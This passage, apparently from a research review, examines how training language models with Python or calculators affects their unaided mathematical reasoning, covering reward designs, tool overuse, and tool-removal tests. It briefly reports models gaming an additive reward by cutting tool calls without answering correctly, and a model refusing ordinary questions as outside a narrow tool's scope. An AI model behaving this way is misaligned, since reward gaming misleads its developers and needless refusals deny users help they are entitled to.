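The version with Python needed 400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the text version took 1,080. By the end of training, nearly 98% of the Python version's responses contained code, and their average length had fallen from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute the initial drop in length to code replacing long written calculations, so the model got less and less practice at them. But its 67.0% score was measured with Python running, so its lead over the text version doesn't show how well either would calculate unaided.

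Li and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and applied GRPO directly to base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, using 28,740 competition problems and 16 attempts at each. The share of responses containing code still rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points higher than with the same kind of training without a tool. A model can therefore learn to call Python more often from rewards for correct answers alone, provided it sometimes writes code to begin with.

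ToRL's default settings also kept some written reasoning in the training. Because running code slows training down, the system executed only one program per response, and the model had to finish in text. Allowing two programs raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for code that didn't run. This brought no improvement, and they suspect it encouraged programs too simple to solve the problem.

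### Demonstrations and rewards in Countdown

Xu and Wang separated the effect of showing a model how to use a calculator from the effect of rewarding it. In their task, Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers using arithmetic to reach a target that changes each time. The calculator only evaluates expressions, so the model has to find a promising one itself.

To make demonstrations, they searched existing solutions for arithmetic errors. At each error they inserted a calculator call with the correct value and had a model continue from there. If a solution was already right, they added a call at the end to confirm it. They then used reinforcement learning with a method similar to GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. On 1,024 new puzzles, the models solved these percentages at the first attempt:

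| Training | No calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| Demonstrations and 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 56.6 |

Reinforcement learning without a calculator helped far more than demonstrations with one. The best method with a calculator, which discarded groups that gave no training signal, reached 66.0%. With 16 attempts per puzzle, however, it reached 76.6%, only slightly above the 73.7% for calculator demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

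The reward depended on the final answer, not on tool calls, yet the average number of calls rose from below one per response to about one. This fits the example with eight attempts, although such an increase isn't guaranteed. In a run with GRPO itself, reward and tool use collapsed after roughly 30 steps. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to unstable standard deviations in groups with nearly equal rewards.

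Some of these calls replaced no calculation. In one puzzle, the model has to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It works out in writing that 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44, then sends the whole expression to the calculator, which confirms the result. The reward for this attempt reinforces the written arithmetic as well as the call. So a model that calls the calculator often may still be practicing arithmetic.

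### Imitation can spread calls too

A model may also learn to use a tool by imitating another model. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studied a version in which the student writes its own responses and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for that text, not directly on whether its answers are correct.

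One experiment used 6,000 arithmetic problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The prompt allowed the model to calculate directly or call a calculator, and stated a preference for calculating directly. The teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its responses. When training compared whole responses, the student came to call the calculator on nearly every problem, answered almost all of them correctly, and outperformed its teacher. When training compared the models one token at a time, the student made fewer calls and was much less accurate.

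The reason lies in what follows each choice. Once a call has begun, both models simply copy the expression from the problem, so they agree. A written calculation leaves many more places to disagree. Whole-response training counts this later disagreement against the token that led to it. Strauss and colleagues prove that the result is equivalent to imitating an altered teacher, token by token:

$$\bar{\pi}_T(v) \propto \pi_T(v)\, e^{-D(v)}$$

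Here $\pi_T(v)$ is the teacher's real probability for the next token $v$, and $D(v)$ measures how far the student and teacher diverge on the tokens after it. In a simplified example, the decision to call the calculator is a single token with a real probability of 7.2%. If $D$ is 0.1 after starting a call and 5 after starting a direct calculation, the altered teacher calls the calculator about 91% of the time.

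Training therefore strongly pushes a student toward the calculator when it calculates very differently from its teacher, and the student then writes fewer calculations it could learn from. With enough training, calculator calls should become rarer again, because the training objective is optimized only when the student matches the real teacher. Strauss and colleagues tracked calls and overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether the student's own arithmetic changed.

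### Charging for calls

A developer who wants a model to calculate more by itself can make calls costly. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, short for optimal tool calls, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls. Let $m$ be the number of calls in an attempt and $n$ the smallest number with which any attempt so far has solved the problem. In the GRPO version, the factor simplifies to

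$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m + c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \\[2ex] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m + n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls, 3 in their experiments with code. If some attempt has succeeded without a call, an unaided success earns 1 and a success with one call earns 0.81. If every success so far has needed at least one call, one call earns the full reward and two earn 0.87.

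In the example with eight attempts, the charge gives correct unaided attempts an advantage of +0.90 and successful calls +0.40. Unaided attempts still do worse on average, because half of them are wrong. Without the charge, the model does better calculating unaided only when that is more reliable than calling Python. The charge lowers that threshold to a success rate of 81%. It also gives a single unaided success among seven successful calls an advantage of +2.65, where outcome-only reward gives it zero.

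Multiplying the reward for correctness by the reward for making few tool calls ensures that a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead, the model raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

They compared their method with Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code. (The search figures come from a PPO version, which applies the cosine to every problem.)

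| Model and test | Calls, original reward | Calls, OTC | Accuracy, original reward (%) | Accuracy, OTC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions (search) | 3.3 | 1.0 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (search) | 3.7 | 1.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 (code) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 (code) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.3 | 17.5 |

Search calls fell by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy, so many of them had been unnecessary. With code, accuracy fell along with the number of calls, which *AdaTIR* also criticizes. Wang and colleagues call the code results preliminary, and the gap on AIME 2024 is only two problems out of 30. Still, the results fit a difference between the tasks, since a model may already know a fact it looks up, but a small model often can't do the calculation it passes to Python.

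The method's target, the smallest number of calls, is also hard to set. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this number comes from the model's own attempts and shifts as the model changes. If no attempt succeeds without Python, the formula treats one call as ideal and never favors unaided work. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that heavy penalties on tool calls from the start may teach the model to avoid tools even where it needs them.

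Wang and colleagues argue that without a penalty for tool calls, heavy tool use limits how well a model develops its own reasoning. Their evidence is that under the original reward, Qwen2.5-7B searched about twice as often as the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. But how often a model searches may not reflect what it can do without searching. In one of their examples, the Search-R1 model ran three searches to establish that Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, while a model trained with the penalty answered from memory. The Search-R1 model may have known it too. A later version of the work, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, makes the more cautious claim that training for correct answers alone may shift a model's reliance from its own reasoning to tools.

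## How models reason while a tool is available

Researchers have found that when a model could solve a problem in writing but also has access to Python, it may leave the calculation to Python, do the calculation itself and use Python to check it, or do worse than it would have without Python.

### Calls on problems the model can solve alone

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often models call Python on problems they can solve without it. Each model first tried all 1,319 GSM8K test problems eight times using only written reasoning. Problems it solved in at least half the attempts counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The model then tried every problem eight more times with a Python interpreter it could use or ignore.

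The models averaged 0.93 calls per easy problem, almost as many as per hard problem. ReTool-32B, the model produced by Feng and colleagues' method, made 3.09 calls per easy problem, and its accuracy on these problems fell from 98.1% without Python to 91.8% with it. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with Python. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

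| Model | Calls per easy problem | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1 → 91.8 | 13.0 → 12.2 | 94.9 → 88.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2 → 97.6 | 8.1 → 10.3 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 89.9 → 96.9 | 19.3 → 52.7 | 82.0 → 92.0 |

The split itself exaggerates the losses on easy problems. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In 64% of cases, it will get at least four of eight attempts right, and the problem will count as easy, with an average score of 61%. On any second test, with or without a tool, that average will drop to 50%. In the other 36% of cases, the problem will count as hard, with an average score of 31%, which will rise to 50% on the second test.

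The figures for all problems avoid this selection effect because they include every problem regardless of score. ReTool-32B still loses 6.1 points across all problems, so selection explains very little of its decline. Gemini 3 Pro's loss shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. Its score on hard problems rose by 51 points, partly because of Python and perhaps partly because of selection.

Of the 15 models with known group sizes, 13 did worse overall with Python. One exception is SimpleTIR-7B, whose training discarded attempts containing turns that achieved nothing. The other is Claude Haiku 4.5, but it solved only 36% of GSM8K without a tool, while Codex scored 65.6% in 2022, so something in the test setup probably went wrong.

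Zeng and colleagues also grouped GSM8K and AIME problems by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 1,024 attempts without tools, so each solve rate has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. On problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without tools, the model still did worse with Python. It averaged 2.2 Python calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made no calls on those it had solved less than 20% of the time.

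The direction of these losses is more certain than their size. With Python, Qwen3-8B solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems in the first comparison but 86.1% in another of the paper's experiments. That 8.5-point difference is larger than most of the losses in the table.

### A tool can do harm without being called

GPT-5.2 lost 3.8 points overall while making about one call per ten problems. Calls alone could explain that loss only if more than a third of them made the model miss a problem it would otherwise have got right. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the extra text in the context interferes with the model's reasoning. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separate three effects: the loss caused by the changed prompt, the loss caused by following the calling format, and the gain from running the tool. They find that the gain often doesn't make up for the losses when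 a question contains distracting material.

Some models also seem to treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 short questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that couldn't help. For example, they had to find the indefinite integral of $x^2$ while they had a tool for definite integrals. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the selection effect did not contribute to the drop.

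Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4% when a tool was available, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast's score did not fall. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict what the model may answer raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.6% to 93.4%.

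A model that recovers its accuracy after an added instruction can't have lost the knowledge. A drop in accuracy while a tool is present is therefore poor evidence for replacement. (A general Python interpreter probably invites this misunderstanding less than a tool with one narrow purpose.)

### Reducing the calls

Training with outcome-only reward can make a model call Python more often. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReTool's method, the model's calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. This isn't necessarily overuse, because before training it could reliably solve only 9 of the 60 problems unaided.

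The results on GSM8K are clearer. Zeng and colleagues continued training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each tool call in a correct attempt. The 7B model's calls per GSM8K problem fell from 2.2 to 0.3, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. Across GSM8K and two years of AIME, calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, and average accuracy changed by at most about a point. However, the 7B model lost 4 points on AIME 2024, where it may have needed some of the calls.

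The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred response contained few tool calls, typically none or one, and the other contained many. After this training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its GSM8K accuracy with Python rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. That is close to the 94.9% it had reached without a tool, so the training seems mainly to have reduced an overuse of Python that had been lowering the model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B also improved on GSM8K and AIME 2025, but on AIME 2024 it fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

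Zeng and colleagues attribute the unnecessary calls partly to models underestimating what they can do without tools. Frequent calls alone don't establish this, because when training rewards only the outcome, even a tiny gain in reliability justifies a call. Better evidence is that models call Python where it makes them less accurate. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that telling models to call tools "only if necessary" hardly changes their behavior, and examines whether the network nevertheless represents that a tool is unnecessary.

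On other problems, models need the tool calls. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a long logical formula one term at a time. Given the first 255 terms and 32 rows of data, Claude Opus 4.8 found the next term in none of 100 attempts without a tool and in 49 of 50 with code execution. In another test, two smaller Qwen3 models solved one step with a program and then had to do the next without running code. They did no better than guessing, even though the earlier program was still in their context.

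### More correct answers, weaker arguments

On problems harder than those in GSM8K, a model can use Python to find an answer without working out why it is right. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia. They tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems for which GPT-5 rated Python helpful but not sufficient.

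They measured the quality of the reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions to a problem and chose the one with less serious errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. Finally, a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps, scored each solution. All figures are percentages, and the arrows again lead from the version without the tool to the version with it:

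| Model | Correct answers | Judge prefers solution with tool | Reference steps missing | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average of all seven | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

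The paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of up to 19.3 points with the tool and says that the judge preferred solutions without it up to 41.5% more often. These figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, and the judge had almost no preference between its solutions with and without the tool. The 41.5% figure is for GPT-4.1-mini, which became slightly less accurate with the tool. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions with code.

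GPT-5 found fewer arithmetic mistakes in solutions written with the tool, but for nearly all models it found more unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies. The drop in arithmetic mistakes is expected when Python does the arithmetic. The rise in the other errors is harder to interpret because it depends on what GPT-5 counts as an unjustified step.

### Is a shorter argument a worse one?

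Each of the three measures can penalize a good solution. The count of missing steps compares a solution with a single reference, so a valid proof that uses a different method scores badly. Without the tool, solutions lacked 46.2% of the reference steps on average, and that share was only 2.6 points higher with the tool. The step score is low for GPT-5, the most accurate model, and highest for GPT-4.1-mini, one of the least accurate. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers have trouble with long, complex reasoning.

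Using only correct answers may also skew the comparison. If a tool lets a model solve harder problems, its correct answers will include solutions to those problems, which may well have more gaps. Problem difficulty could also explain the finding that arguments get worse as the number of calls rises, since hard problems probably lead to more calls.

The judge also has no access to the detailed reasoning of models such as o4-mini, which OpenAI doesn't publish, so a derivation missing from the solution might still appear in that reasoning.

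Two problems from the paper's appendix show what a good argument needs. The first asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that found three such sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. It concluded that the result "strongly suggests" there are no others. One inequality would have completed the proof. If the smallest number is $n$, the two products add up to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$, and the third is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$. The difference between these bounds is

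$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) - (n+4)(n+5) = (n-6)(n+3)$$

which is positive for every $n$ above 6. Only six starting numbers remain, with 15 ways to form the pairs for each. A script can check those 90 cases as rigorously as a person can. Gemini's mistake was to omit the reason why a finite search was enough.

In the second problem, a chess king that can't move within its column starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board and has to visit as many cells as possible without repeating any. o4-mini correctly answered 43, but it wrote a long, incomplete argument about crossings between columns and then referred to a computer search. A full proof of the upper limit takes two sentences. Every move switches between odd- and even-numbered columns, and the even-numbered columns have only 21 cells. A path that starts in column 1 can therefore visit at most 22 cells in odd-numbered columns, or 43 cells in total.

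Length is thus a poor guide to quality. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did find real gaps in 38 of 70 solutions (54.3%) when they read the ten from each model that automatic measures had flagged as most suspicious. This selected sample doesn't show how common such gaps are overall.

GPT-4.1 could also write fuller arguments with the tool still available. When it was prompted to treat code output only as a hint, the judge preferred the new solutions to its ordinary tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of cases, although accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Preference training raised that rate to 58.2%, with accuracy at 27.6%. So at least part of the weakness comes from how the model uses the tool by default, which an instruction or a little training can change.

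### How much the models write

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that access to Python wasn't enough to make models replace written calculation with code, a change that should shorten their responses. They fine-tuned a 32B model on solutions written with a general hint to use code. In 68.2% of the cases where this model used code, it was checking something it had already worked out in writing. Models given the hint also often rechecked Python's results in writing. When tokens were limited, the hint gave no clear advantage over written reasoning alone.

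The researchers then edited solutions to 30 problems by hand. Where the model began a tedious calculation, they inserted a remark that Python could simplify it, followed by the start of a program. Where it began to recheck a result, they inserted a reminder that it didn't need to doubt Python's calculations. On one problem, these changes saved about 5,000 tokens. After training on the 30 examples, the 32B model used about 30% fewer tokens than the original model without tools, with similar accuracy on AIME 2024 (72.1% against 72.9%). For a 1.5B model, the method reduced token use by about 50%.

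ReTool's responses also became shorter during reinforcement learning, but the model had access to Python both before and after. Meanwhile, the number of lines in its programs grew nearly fivefold, so some of its writing moved from prose into code.

The design of the tool matters too. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) compares agents that handle alarms by calling ready-made tools with agents that write new code each time. With ready-made tools, the agents wrote 6,225 tokens per alarm instead of 14,998. Most of the reduction was in code, but the sub-agent, which did most of the coding, also wrote half as much reasoning.

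*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents that work with images wrote slightly more when they had tools. DeepEyesV2 wrote 445 tokens per problem with its tools and 413 when told not to write code, and Thyme wrote 272 with tools and 259 without. In one case, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote a program that only displayed the photograph again, and then answered.

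Guo and colleagues also replaced the output of DeepEyesV2's tools with a blank before the agent gave its final answer. This left the answer's correctness unchanged in 83% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of task. So for most of these problems, the agent didn't need the tool's output, and calling the tool replaced little of the agent's own work.

### What a token count leaves out

A response that is 4,000 tokens shorter saves the model 4,000 forward passes and leaves it with fewer written intermediate results to build on. (Counts of written tokens omit the work of processing the tool's output, which can be long.)

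The token count doesn't measure what the network computes during each forward pass. If the network also estimates the product while it writes `print(347 * 289)`, the estimate adds no tokens to the response.

A model can write fewer tokens while doing more computation internally. The two-layer network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* learned to do its steps in its forward passes, so it could stop writing them out.

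## Mathematical ability when the tool is removed

Researchers have to remove the tool to learn what a model could do alone, because neither the number of tool calls nor the length of a response measures this.

### The matched removal test

Two copies of one model train in the same way, except that only one has a tool, and then both solve new problems without the tool.

Let $a_0$ be the tool-free accuracy of the model before training, $a_N$ that of the copy trained without the tool and $a_T$ that of the copy trained with it. The effect of the tool is

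$$a_T - a_N = (a_T - a_0) - (a_N - a_0)$$

Suppose a model is tested without the tool and scores 40% before training. On the same test after training, a copy trained without the tool scores 60% and a copy trained with it scores 50%. Training with the tool raised accuracy by 10 points, but the same practice without it raised accuracy by 20. Testing only the copy trained with the tool, before and after training, would make the tool look helpful.

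The problems have to be moderately difficult, and there have to be many of them. A model that solves none at the start can't score any lower later, and a model whose ability has declined may still solve very easy ones. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving each problem, the difference between their scores after one attempt at the 30 AIME problems has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 problems, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

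Few studies train the same model on the same data with and without tools, then compare both versions without tools. *Tool-to-Self* does this for images. In mathematics, Xu and Wang trained models with and without a calculator under matched settings, but they tested each model under the conditions it had trained in. The closest experiment in mathematics is from 2023.

### An early test with the calls disabled

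*Toolformer* fine-tuned GPT-J on web text with tool calls and their results inserted. In one example, the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and its result, 0.29, come just before "29%" in a sentence about how many participants passed a test.

To test the model without tools, the researchers set the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. They compared it with the original GPT-J and with a version fine-tuned on web text without calls. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of simple word problems:

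| Version of GPT-J | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuned on text without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuned on text with calls, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuned on text with calls, calls enabled | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |

The first number a model wrote usually counted as its answer, which left little room for written reasoning. Even so, the version trained with tool calls did better than both other versions when it couldn't make calls. The researchers suppose that training on many examples of calls and their results improved the model's own mathematics. That would be internalization, which is plausible because the results were not masked from the loss, so the model was trained to predict them.

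This comparison is open to doubt, however, because the two fine-tuned versions didn't train on quite the same material. The method kept a call only if the call and its result made the following text easier to predict, and it dropped texts left with no calls. For the calculator, it considered only texts with at least three numbers. The version with calls may therefore have seen more text in which numbers matter. The method also produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

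With its calls disabled, the model also completed more factual statements correctly than the version trained without calls (22.1% compared with 19.2% on one set). A calculator doesn't help with such statements, so part of what the model learned may be to give a short answer immediately, which would also raise its arithmetic scores.

These results are mild evidence against replacement, but GPT-J solved fewer than one in ten word problems to begin with, so it had very little ability to lose.

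### A penalty on calls for easy problems

*AdaTIR* penalizes tool calls, as *OTC* does, but only on problems that are easy for the model. It applied ReTool's training recipe to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 16 attempts per problem and at most four calls per attempt. A problem counts as easy if fewer than 80% of the attempts fail, so four correct attempts out of 16 are enough. On easy problems, a correct attempt with $N$ calls incurs a penalty proportional to $\sin(\pi N/8)$, so the first call adds more to the penalty than any later one.

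A plain penalty causes trouble when every attempt is correct. The rewards then differ only in the number of calls, so the formula for the advantage punishes correct attempts that made more calls than average. To prevent this, the method computes one advantage for correctness, $A^{\text{acc}}$, and another for economy, $A^{\text{eff}}$, and limits the second by the size of the first. For a correct attempt, the total is

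$$A = A^{\text{acc}} + 0.9 \cdot \text{clip}(A^{\text{eff}}, -c, c), \qquad c = 0.99\,|A^{\text{acc}}| + 0.0001$$

where "clip" cuts off values outside the range from $-c$ to $c$. A wrong attempt gets only $A^{\text{acc}}$.

In the earlier example with eight attempts at 347 × 289, outcome-only reward gave every correct attempt an advantage of +0.58. With this method, a correct attempt with one Python call gets +0.06, a correct attempt without any calls gets +1.09, and wrong attempts still get −1.73. Training therefore barely reinforces a successful call, but doesn't discourage it. If all eight attempts are correct, no advantage exceeds 0.0001 in size. In a test on a smaller model, training with the plain penalty broke down after about 1,100 steps, while training with the limit remained stable.

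These results, measured with Python available, compare the 7B model with a version trained on the same recipe without the penalty. Accuracy is a percentage averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Test | Calls, no penalty | Calls, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.02 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 33.8 | 37.1 |
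| AIME 2025 | 2.01 | 1.57 | 27.1 | 27.3 |

The GSM8K row is from a nearly tool-free test. The model averaged 0.02 calls per problem, so it used Python in at most about one response in 50 and solved at least 90% of the problems by written reasoning alone. A model trained with access to Python can therefore do grade-school arithmetic in writing.

It is harder to tell how much of that ability is new. Before training, the model solved 61.9% of GSM8K without tools, but only 17.3% when the prompt offered it Python. Since the prompt affected its score this much, the model may have failed many problems because of the format rather than the arithmetic.

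The version without the penalty may not have needed its tool calls either. One problem was to find how much a candle shrinks between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. if it loses 2 centimeters an hour. The model wrote that 4 × 2 = 8 and then ran a Python program to multiply the same numbers.

The removal test reduced the number of permitted calls from four to zero. With no calls permitted, the penalized model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained without the penalty, a lead *AdaTIR* attributes to internalization. Since both models had trained with Python, the lead is evidence that penalizing calls preserves or builds more unaided ability than tool training without a penalty, but not that ordinary tool training destroys ability.

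Removing Python added less than 2 points to the penalized models' lead on AIME 2024. With four calls permitted, they were already ahead by 3.3 points at the larger size and 2.9 at the smaller. The test has 30 problems, so a lead of 4.8 points is about one and a half problems.

The way the test removed Python probably favored the penalized model as well. The prompt still offered both models Python, but any attempt to run code returned a message that the budget was exhausted and that they should continue without it. A model that usually made two calls per problem would use more of its 4,096 tokens on programs that never ran. Some of the penalized model's lead may therefore come from a weaker habit of calling Python rather than from better mathematical ability.

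Working without Python accounted for a larger share of the penalized model's errors than of the other model's. Excluding problems that both models failed, 91.6% of the penalized model's errors on GSM8K came from calculations or deductions it attempted without Python and got wrong, compared with 32.8% for the other model. On AIME, that share was 26.5%, compared with 8.1% for the other model, while confusing tool output caused 38.2% of the penalized model's errors and 57.7% of the other model's.

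One of these unaided errors concerns a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The problem asks for how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens the second player can force a win. The model marked a stack of 3 as a loss for the player to move, but that player can win by taking 1 and leaving 2, a losing position. The model then concluded that only multiples of 5 lose, counted the other numbers by mistake and answered 1,620. The second player can force a win when dividing the number of tokens by 5 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. This gives 809 stacks, which a few lines of Python would have found.

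### Switching off execution partway through

Koplow and colleagues removed the tool in the middle of a task instead of after training. In their formula puzzle, each term multiplies three of 12 data bits, so it equals 1 only if all three bits are 1. The model has to find the next term from the first $g$ terms and 32 rows of data. In each row, switches determine which of the known terms count. The label $y$ is

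$$y = \Big(\bigoplus_{j=1}^{g} a_j M_j(v)\Big) \oplus M_{g+1}(v)$$

where $v$ stands for the data bits, $M_j$ for the $j$-th term and $a_j$ for its switch. The symbol $\oplus$ means addition that keeps only whether the sum is even (0) or odd (1).

Suppose three known terms are switched on in a row and have the values 1, 0 and 1. Their sum is even, so they contribute 0. If the label is 1, the new term must equal 1, so all three of its bits must be 1 in that row. By comparing such rows, a solver can narrow down the 220 possible sets of three bits. The method stays the same as the formula grows, but it takes more computation. If about half the known terms are switched on in each row, the solver has to evaluate roughly 500 terms across the 32 rows when there are 31 known terms, and about 4,000 when there are 255.

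GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both set to reason at length in writing, gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors cut off four more of Sol's attempts with code.)

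The removal experiment used two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B. With code execution, Qwen3-30B was nearly perfect on long formulas and Qwen3-4B also did well. The researchers switched execution off after a successful step with 31 known terms, left the program in the context, and let the model revise its next answer up to three times.

In 500 trials each, the 4B model's first answer was right 0.2% of the time and the 30B model's 0.4%. Random guessing would give 0.45%. Revision didn't help, and the 4B model ended with 0% accuracy.

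Both models failed the second step because they had never been able to do it without tools, where they were already close to guessing on formulas of this length. Having a working program in the context didn't change that, since they would still have had to carry out its hundreds of operations themselves. This collapse therefore doesn't show lost ability. The experiment involved no training, so the models' weights were the same before and after they used the tool.

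A test can detect a loss of ability only if the model sometimes succeeds without tools. Formulas with 15 known terms would suit Opus 4.8, which solved six of ten. The puzzle would become a matched removal test if researchers gave the model these formulas before and after training with code execution, and did the same with a copy trained without code execution.

### Frontier scores with and without tools

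Laboratories often test their strongest models on the same benchmark with and without tools. A common choice is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from mathematics and many other academic fields. The table below combines scores, in percent, from laboratories' own reports, as collected by the trade magazine R&D World (2026) and the software company Vellum.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
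|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

The better a model does without tools, the less it tends to gain from them. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score in both columns. These results rule out a crude version of replacement, in which models that use tools well can do very little math without them.

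The difference between the columns measures how much tools help on this test, which depends on the questions as well as the model, so it doesn't show that the models are absorbing what their tools do. Tools on such exams usually include web search, so part of the gain comes from looking up facts rather than calculating. A small difference can also mean that a model uses its tools badly. In Zeng and colleagues' test of tool overuse, most models scored lower with Python than without it.

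Not every laboratory publishes scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 57.2% with tools but doesn't give a score without them.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

A stricter test forbids written reasoning as well as tools, so the model must answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems this way, and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

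The model's accuracy when answering immediately rose to 51% when the prompt contained the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers, though they contain no information about the problem. Measured internal capacity therefore depends on the prompt, even when the model writes no reasoning.

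Memorization is another complication. Without any reasoning, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80% to 90% of older, widely published competition problems, and its accuracy hardly depended on their difficulty. A model that was calculating the answers would do worse on harder problems, so Opus 4.5 had probably memorized many of them from its training data.

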